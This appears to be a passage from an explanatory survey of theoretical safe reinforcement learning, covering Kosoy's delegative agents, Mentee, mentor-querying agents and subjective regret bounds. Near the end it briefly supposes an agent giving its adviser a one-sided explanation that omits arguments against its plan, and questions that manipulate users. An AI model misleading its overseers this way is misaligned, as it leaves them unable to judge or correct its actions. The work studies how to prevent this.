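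*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this kind of expansion to environments with random transitions. These results support Kosoy's expectation that an agent can expand a set of safe actions with little computation. But they rely heavily on the assumption of gradual change, which excludes sudden cliffs. The rule that the agent must be able to return is also stricter than Kosoy's definition of a trap, because it forbids moving permanently to an equally good place.

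### Optimism where mistakes are cheap

Kosoy suggests that an agent be optimistic only about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss, and pessimistic about the rest. The bird can assume that an untried lever is good, because one disappointing try does little harm. An agent in front of two unlabelled buttons should assume that either may lead to Hell, and look for a notice. This rule is not Bayes-optimal, since it rejects the test with a 1% risk, but Kosoy thinks it may be a good enough approximation.

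*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents an algorithm that works in a similar way. It has a cautious fallback policy and a budget for the damage it may do in one episode. Before each action, it adds the damage so far to a pessimistic estimate of the damage from taking that action and then switching to the fallback. With a budget of 10 and damage of 6 so far, it would take an action with an estimate of 3 but switch to the fallback if the estimate were 5. It plans optimistically in a learned simulation, where mistakes do no real damage.

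Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected damage stays within the budget in every episode and the average regret per episode goes to 0. In tests on a real remote-controlled race car, the algorithm earned about twice as much reward as its fallback policy while staying within the budget. However, it relies on a reset after each episode. Wendl and colleagues leave open how to learn in a single run without resets, where traps matter most.

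A selective rule could also help when every mistake is reversible. Kosoy calls serious but reversible mistakes *quasi-traps*. The usual regret bounds grow with the diameter or a similar quantity, so the worst mistake possible anywhere in the environment determines the guarantee, even if no sensible agent would make it. For example, a factory robot might be able to repair most errors in 10 steps but have one lever that stops the machine for 1,000. That lever raises the diameter from about 10 to about 1,000. UCRL2's bound on the total loss becomes 100 times as large, and the robot needs 10,000 times as many steps before the bound on its average loss is as low as it would be without the lever. Yet if the lever is harmful under every hypothesis, the robot can leave it alone.

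Kosoy expects that applying the safety envelope to quasi-traps would give much better bounds, which depend on the mistakes an agent might reasonably make. Such bounds would imply that the agent learns from less data, and learns within episodes as well as between them. Kosoy proposes this as a research direction and gives no theorem. It also requires deciding which mistakes count as serious, which depends on the horizon.

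### Agents that experiment with programs

Planning is hard partly because it raises difficult mathematical questions, such as which assignment of truth values satisfies every clause of a logical formula. Kosoy's *metacognitive agents*, besides acting on the world, learn the answers by running programs and observing their output. Such an agent has beliefs about what programs will output, revises them as it sees results, and uses them to plan. Running a program is usually harmless, so the agent can learn about computations by trial and error even if the outside world is full of traps.

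In a simplified model, the agent's prior is too complicated to plan with directly, but the agent can quickly calculate the prior's predictions after any history. It can therefore simulate entire lifetimes according to its beliefs and use them to look for a simpler description of the prior, such as a rule for recognising safe actions together with a small set of environments where following the rule never causes a long-term loss. It then uses an ordinary learning algorithm to act on this description. As it gains experience, it keeps testing new descriptions against its updated beliefs, because a simple one may become accurate only later.

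In the game with the rooms, for instance, every clause may happen to contain at least one variable without a negation, so setting all variables to true satisfies the formula. An agent that simulated this policy once under each hypothesis would find that it always leads to Heaven, and could safely use it in the real game. If the formula had no such pattern, the agent might not find a good policy by simulation in any reasonable time, since running programs does not make NP-hard problems easy. A metacognitive agent can do well only if its prior has regularities that it can discover.

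Research on automata, simple machines with finitely many states, gives some reason to think that the agent would not need to run too many programs. A learner can identify an unknown automaton with a polynomial number of questions if it can run the automaton on inputs of its choice and receives an input that exposes the error whenever it guesses wrongly how the automaton works. A metacognitive agent can run any program it likes, and it discovers an error whenever a program's output differs from its prediction.

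Kosoy contrasts this with logical induction, an earlier method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. Logical induction learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, whereas a metacognitive agent chooses which programs to run. The guarantees of logical induction also concern only the long-run accuracy of beliefs, not how well an agent achieves its goals.

The assumption that computing is harmless does not always hold. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions programs that exploit a hardware flaw, and suggests that slightly randomising the code before each run might protect the agent. Computing also takes time, which an agent may not have if it is already in danger.

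In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for the research group CORAL, Kosoy lists metacognitive agents among the group's main subjects and says they could explain, among other things, how to navigate traps. In a later review of the agenda, Kosoy called the framework increasingly important but said a thorough analysis was still pending. Two papers that Kosoy announced in 2025 instead cover online learning, where an agent only makes predictions, and a general theory of regret bounds.

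## Guarantees for agents that can ask an adviser

An agent facing two unlabelled buttons has no evidence about which one leads to Hell, so even a perfect planner with unlimited computing power picks that button half the time. If the agent can hand the decision to an adviser who knows what each button does, a regret bound becomes possible again, even for classes of environments that contain traps.

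### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy adds one action to the MDP, written ⊥, which hands the current step to the adviser. The adviser then takes an ordinary action, with the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the new state. The adviser's policy υ depends only on the current state. Kosoy calls it ε-sane if it meets two conditions in every state:

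- υ never takes a trap.
- υ takes some Blackwell-optimal action with probability greater than ε.

An adviser who avoids the deadly actions and picks at random among five harmless ones, one of which is optimal, is ε-sane for any ε below 1/5. An agent that always delegates to such an adviser is safe but can do badly. If the bird's two levers give 0.6 and 0.5 on average and its adviser picks one at random, a bird that always delegates averages 0.55, a regret of 0.05 at every γ. To do better, the bird has to learn from the adviser which actions are safe, and from experience which of those are best.

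Each of the agent's N hypotheses is a pair, consisting of a transition rule and an adviser policy that is ε-sane for it. The agent starts out thinking all N equally likely, and proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of every interval of T steps, it draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs, as in posterior sampling.
2. At each step, it looks up an optimal action for that hypothesis, choosing one that the hypothetical adviser takes with probability above ε.
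3. It takes this action itself only if the adviser might take it under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates.
4. It updates its beliefs on the new state and, if it delegated, on what the adviser did.
5. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If the drawn hypothesis is among them, the agent takes any action that passes the test in step 3 until the interval ends, and delegates when there is none.

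In the two-button example, the hypotheses are "environment X, and the adviser presses A" and "environment Y, and the adviser presses B". The first condition excludes an adviser who presses B in X. Suppose the agent draws X and wants to press A. Under the other hypothesis the adviser would never press A, so the agent delegates. The adviser presses the right button, and the agent reaches Heaven with no regret. In the earlier example, where action a gives 1 per step and b is a trap, the agent also delegates once, sees the adviser take a, and takes a itself from then on.

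The algorithm is safe because the true adviser never takes a trap, so no trap can pass the test in step 3 while the true hypothesis remains. Delegations are rare because each one is informative. When the agent delegates over a proposed action, the adviser has at least an ε chance of taking that action under the drawn hypothesis, but no chance under some other hypothesis whose probability is at least η. Seeing what the adviser does therefore reduces the agent's uncertainty by an amount of order ηε on average. The initial uncertainty is only ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). With N = 10, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, Kosoy's exact formula gives a limit of about 6,000.

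### What the bound amounts to

Averaged over the hypotheses, the regret is at most a constant times

ηN + t̄/T + √((1−γ)·T·ln N/η) + (1−γ)·T·ln N·(1/ε + A)/η²

where A is the number of actions and t̄ measures how much a mistake can cost when it is not a trap. The first term covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, after which the agent may fall into a trap. The second covers harmless but wasteful positions in which the agent may find itself at the end of an interval. The third is the cost of acting on wrong hypotheses while learning, and the fourth is the cost of intervals that contain delegations.

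Decreasing η makes the first term smaller and increasing T makes the second smaller, but both changes make the last two larger. Kosoy balances the terms by letting η shrink like (1−γ)^(1/4) and T grow like (1−γ)^(−1/4). All four terms then shrink like (1−γ)^(1/4), and with high probability the agent delegates on the order of (1−γ)^(−1/4) times over its infinite life.

A guarantee that holds for each hypothesis, not only on average, adds another factor of N to the regret bound, which then grows like N^1.5. The table leaves out all other constants, and the bound is vacuous wherever it exceeds 1.

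| 1−γ | Regret bound, N = 2 | Regret bound, N = 10 | Regret bound, N = 100 | Delegations, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.28 | 3.2 | 100 | 320 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.028 | 0.32 | 10 | 3,200 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0028 | 0.032 | 1 | 32,000 |

With ten hypotheses, the bound is vacuous until 1−γ falls below one in a million. Reducing the bound tenfold requires a horizon 10,000 times as long. The bound is an upper limit on the agent's losses and probably overstates them by a wide margin, since the agent loses nothing in the two-button example. But the theorem does not give a useful guarantee for a realistic number of hypotheses. It also covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to choose γ in advance because η and T depend on it.

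### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It has one prior that gives every computable environment nonzero probability and another over the policies its mentor might follow. At each step it either defers to the mentor or takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

How often it defers depends on how much it expects to learn. The probability is

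Σ 1/(m²(m+1)) · min{1, (c/m) · G(m, k)}

The sum runs over all lengths m ≥ 1 and, for each m, over k from 0 to m−1. G(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring, and c is a constant that the designer picks. Including recent expectations makes Mentee more likely to complete a long stretch of mentoring once it has begun one. Simpler rules fail in environments this general. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t may never notice something visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

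Two results hold with probability 1, provided Mentee does not become ever more far-sighted. Its probability of deferring goes to 0, and in the limit its expected future reward is at least what the mentor could expect from the same position. The first result holds because Mentee would gain an infinite amount of information if it kept deferring with at least some fixed probability, but its priors contain only a finite amount of uncertainty. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it predicts correctly what the mentor's policy would earn. It already predicts correctly what its own policy earns, so it would notice if the mentor's were better.

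But "the same position" may be Hell. Suppose Mentee faces the two buttons and also thinks the mentor is equally likely to press A or B. By deferring, it would gain two bits of information, one about the buttons and one about the mentor. With c = 0.1, it defers on the first step with a probability of about 0.11. Otherwise it presses a button without any evidence, so overall it goes to Hell about 44% of the time. Both results still hold in this case. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that the agent may still destroy itself while trying to collect reward. Kosoy's agent avoids this by delegating whenever it cannot tell that an action is safe. Cohen and colleagues point out that Mentee cannot do this, because in a general environment the same state may never recur.

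Mentee was tested on a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Some squares gave a reward of 1 three times in four, but the nearest was at least five moves from the start. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, one of them a Thompson sampler. Those three agents all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of its steps.

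Beating the mentor is the more interesting result, because the mentor wanders at random and shows only where it is safe to go. The comparison with the other agents is less fair, because only Mentee had help from someone who knew where every trap was.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues consider MDPs with infinitely many states, because a real agent probably never sees exactly the same state twice. Each state is a list of n numbers describing the agent's situation. The agent has no prior over environments and never sees a reward. At each of T steps, it can ask a mentor what to do. Its regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the starting state, minus what the agent earns. This regret includes the effects of past mistakes, so if the mentor would have gone to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, it is T−1.

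The proof depends on an assumption called local generalisation. Let πᵐ(s) be the mentor's action in state s. For any two states s and s′, the assumption requires that

the difference between the results of πᵐ(s) and πᵐ(s′), both taken in s, is at most L · (distance from s to s′)

The difference here is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two actions give to any set of next states. If L is 2 and the states are 0.01 apart, copying the mentor's action from s′ changes these probabilities by at most 0.02. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also good for a 3.1 mm spot. The assumption may fail if the danger rises abruptly at 3 mm and the description of the state records only size. A better description would put the two cases far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far its current state is from those it has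 asked about.

Plaut and colleagues reach their result by three reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

The first starts from the standard problem, in which the learner predicts each of the mentor's actions and then sees it. If the learner instead sees the action only when it asks, and asks at random k times in T steps on average, its expected number of mistakes is at most T/k times the number the standard learner makes in k steps. For instance, a learner that makes at most 5 mistakes when it sees every action makes at most 50 on average if it asks on a tenth of the steps.

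The second adds a safety check. Before taking the predicted action, the agent checks whether the mentor took the same action in a state within distance r. If not, it asks the mentor. Any remaining mistake then happens within r of a state where the action was right, so by local generalisation it adds at most L·r to the chance of a catastrophe. With 50 mistakes, L = 1 and r = 0.001, the total added risk is at most 5%.

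The third reduction does not change the algorithm. Here, the catastrophe means moving to worse states than the mentor's action would have led to. If the total risk of this is at most R, the agent loses at most (T+1)·R in reward compared with the mentor. The average loss per step therefore goes to 0 if the total risk does, which is why the second reduction has to limit the total risk, not just the risk per step.

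With suitable choices of k and r, regret and the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to constant and logarithmic factors. When the agent faces the two buttons, it has not yet asked about any state, so every state is unfamiliar and it asks the adviser.

Both quantities become negligible compared with T, but very slowly if n is large. Ignoring constants, the average regret per step falls to 0.1 after 10^(2n+2) steps, which is 10,000 steps for n = 1 and 10²² for n = 10. A camera image consists of far more than ten numbers. Learning is this slow because the agent has to ask about states all over the space, and the number of neighbourhoods of radius r grows like 1/rⁿ. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent existing data so that it doesn't have to cover the space with questions. They also note that reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is a major unsolved problem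 in machine learning.

### How the three guarantees differ

| | Kosoy's agent | Mentee | The agent that asks in unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | Finite MDPs | All computable environments | MDPs with infinitely many states |
| Adviser | Avoids all traps, sometimes acts optimally | Any policy in the agent's list | Any policy in a known class that generalises locally |
| Prior | Over N pairs of environment and adviser | Over environments and over mentors | None |
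| Regret or value compared with | Best policy, from the start | Mentor, from the agent's present position | Mentor, from the start |
| Requests for help | Of order (1−γ)^(−1/4) in total | Probability goes to 0 | Of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

Kosoy's agent is the only one of the three guaranteed to eventually do as well as the best policy. Suppose the adviser mostly takes a safe action that gives 0.5 per step and only occasionally one that gives 0.6. Kosoy's agent ends up with nearly 0.6 per step. The agent that never sees rewards is only guaranteed to match the adviser. But its guarantee holds even if the adviser is mediocre or reckless, because its regret is measured against the adviser's results. An agent that follows its adviser into a trap therefore has no regret by this measure.

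### An adviser who makes mistakes

Kosoy's first condition rules out even rare mistakes by the adviser. The test in step 3 checks only whether the adviser might take an action, however rarely. Suppose the adviser accidentally presses the wrong button 0.1% of the time, and the agent's hypotheses include this. Under both hypotheses the adviser might press either button, so both buttons pass the test and the agent never delegates. It draws a hypothesis, presses the corresponding button, and goes to Hell half the time, whereas delegating would have led there only 0.1% of the time.

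An earlier model of Kosoy's, in which only the adviser sees the rewards, does allow errors, but their probability must shrink faster than e^(−t^(2/3)) as the horizon t grows. At t = 1,000, this expression is below 10⁻⁴³. Kosoy has also outlined a less strict scheme, in which the agent limits how far it departs from the adviser's policy. If the agent is never more than 100 times as likely as the adviser to take any course of action, and the adviser has a one-in-a-million chance of ruin, the agent's chance of ruin is at most 1 in 10,000.

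Kosoy regards the strict conditions as a starting point, and in a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes the method as first solving a problem with as many simplifying assumptions as necessary, then relaxing them. The earlier model required the adviser's most likely action to be the best one, but now the adviser only has to take the best action sometimes. Kosoy's essay *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* also allows for corrupt states, where neither the adviser nor the reward signal is reliable, for instance because someone has manipulated the adviser. The agent treats these states as traps, and the adviser has to be sane only outside them. Kosoy concedes in the essay that even this is unrealistic for humans, because it assumes an adviser who can already avoid every catastrophe.

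A further difficulty is that the definition requires the adviser to be sane in every state, including states that only the agent would bring about. One critic imagined an AI that is halfway through building a nuclear reactor when it hands over to an adviser who doesn't understand reactors. A person who behaves sensibly when left alone may not know which actions are safe partway through the agent's plan.

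Kosoy proposes that the adviser keep a diary of their reasoning, which the agent observes as part of the environment. The adviser would never build a reactor without first writing down how it works, so an agent that imitates the adviser's safe behaviour would have to write a similar explanation first. The adviser could then read it and take over. This helps if the explanation is honest and complete. Kosoy admits that an agent could list every argument for its plan and omit those against it, and suggests having the agent also argue against the plan.

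Another critic asked whether delegation is any safer than having a person review each of the AI's actions. Kosoy replied that the present version is more or less a way to do such a review with less effort. The theorem therefore shows how an agent can gradually rely less on an adviser's knowledge of traps, but the agent remains exposed to dangers the adviser doesn't recognise.

### Where the first adviser's knowledge comes from

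Every adviser must have learned about traps somehow, and most people learn about them from other people. Cohen and colleagues compare this to how parents let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck until the child can judge unfamiliar dangers alone. But this doesn't explain how the first teacher learned about traps.

Kosoy proposes that learning starts from a safe baseline policy, one that rarely does lasting damage but may achieve little. An individual learns this baseline from other people, while humanity as a whole got part of its baseline from evolution, as instinct. To explain how evolution could work without a teacher, Kosoy relies on one of the facts that Taylor wanted to build into the prior: most effects stay local, so random behaviour is unlikely to cause irreversible damage on a global scale. Many organisms died of their mistakes, but life survived, and the survivors' descendants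 inherited better instincts.

This ends the regress by relying on a claim about our world, which is plausible for creatures that act at random and have little power. The claim is less reassuring for an agent that pursues a goal with powerful technology, because such an agent can find the rare actions whose effects spread. Kosoy therefore suggests that an AI imitate humans as a baseline, with limits on how far it may depart from it.

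### Regret by the user's own beliefs

An adviser may also be uncertain. Kosoy's proposal for this case is a subjective regret bound, which compares the AI with the best policy according to what its user believes:

subjective regret of π = V(u*, γ) − V(π, u*, γ)

Here u* is the mixture of environments weighted by the user's beliefs. The quantity is the shortfall from Bayes-optimality, with the user's beliefs in place of the agent's prior, and the AI must bring it to 0 as γ approaches 1. Traps do not make this impossible, because the policy used for comparison is based on no more information about them than the user has.

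Suppose the user is 90% sure which of two buttons leads to Heaven, but the AI doesn't know which one the user favours. If the AI picks at random, its subjective regret is 0.8 half the time, so 0.4 on average. Asking the user one question first reduces this to almost zero. The AI still goes to Hell one time in ten if the user's confidence is justified, and more often if the user is overconfident. The bound only guarantees that, before the AI presses a button, the user has no reason to prefer a different policy. Kosoy values the bound as a certificate of safety in this sense.

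Asking is not always this easy. Users may contradict themselves, change their minds or be unable to answer, and a question can itself manipulate them. Kosoy would have the AI follow a safe baseline at first, such as doing nothing or imitating a human, and depart from it as it learns what the user believes. The AI would ask for a final answer only shortly before it has to do something irreversible, so the user has as long as possible to think.

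The bound also presupposes that the AI can model the user's beliefs accurately. If they are too complex for it, the bound guarantees nothing, and the AI may be capable enough to cause a catastrophe but not to know that the user would object. Kosoy therefore adds a second requirement. For some event S, such as the user taking back control, compare two courses:

- follow the baseline until S, then the best policy by the user's beliefs
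- follow the AI's algorithm until S, then the same best policy

The AI's dangerousness is the expected reward of the first course minus that of the second, and it should be close to zero or negative for every S. Suppose the user is far-sighted, S comes after 1,000 steps, the baseline does no lasting harm, and the best policy then earns 1 per step. An AI that only wastes the 1,000 steps has a dangerousness near 0, while one with a 5% chance of falling into Hell before S has a dangerousness of about 0.05. Without S, an AI could pass the test by doing no immediate harm, even if it destroyed opportunities that only a better policy would have used.

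Kosoy thinks an AI could keep its dangerousness low by acting only on user beliefs that it has checked. If it asks randomly chosen questions and keeps predicting the answers correctly, it has evidence about the user's beliefs that doesn't depend on its own prior. When its predictions fail, it can return to the baseline. But Kosoy thinks this might not work, because even if the AI becomes confident that the user would approve a plan, no number of questions shows that the user would still approve after hearing the best argument against it.
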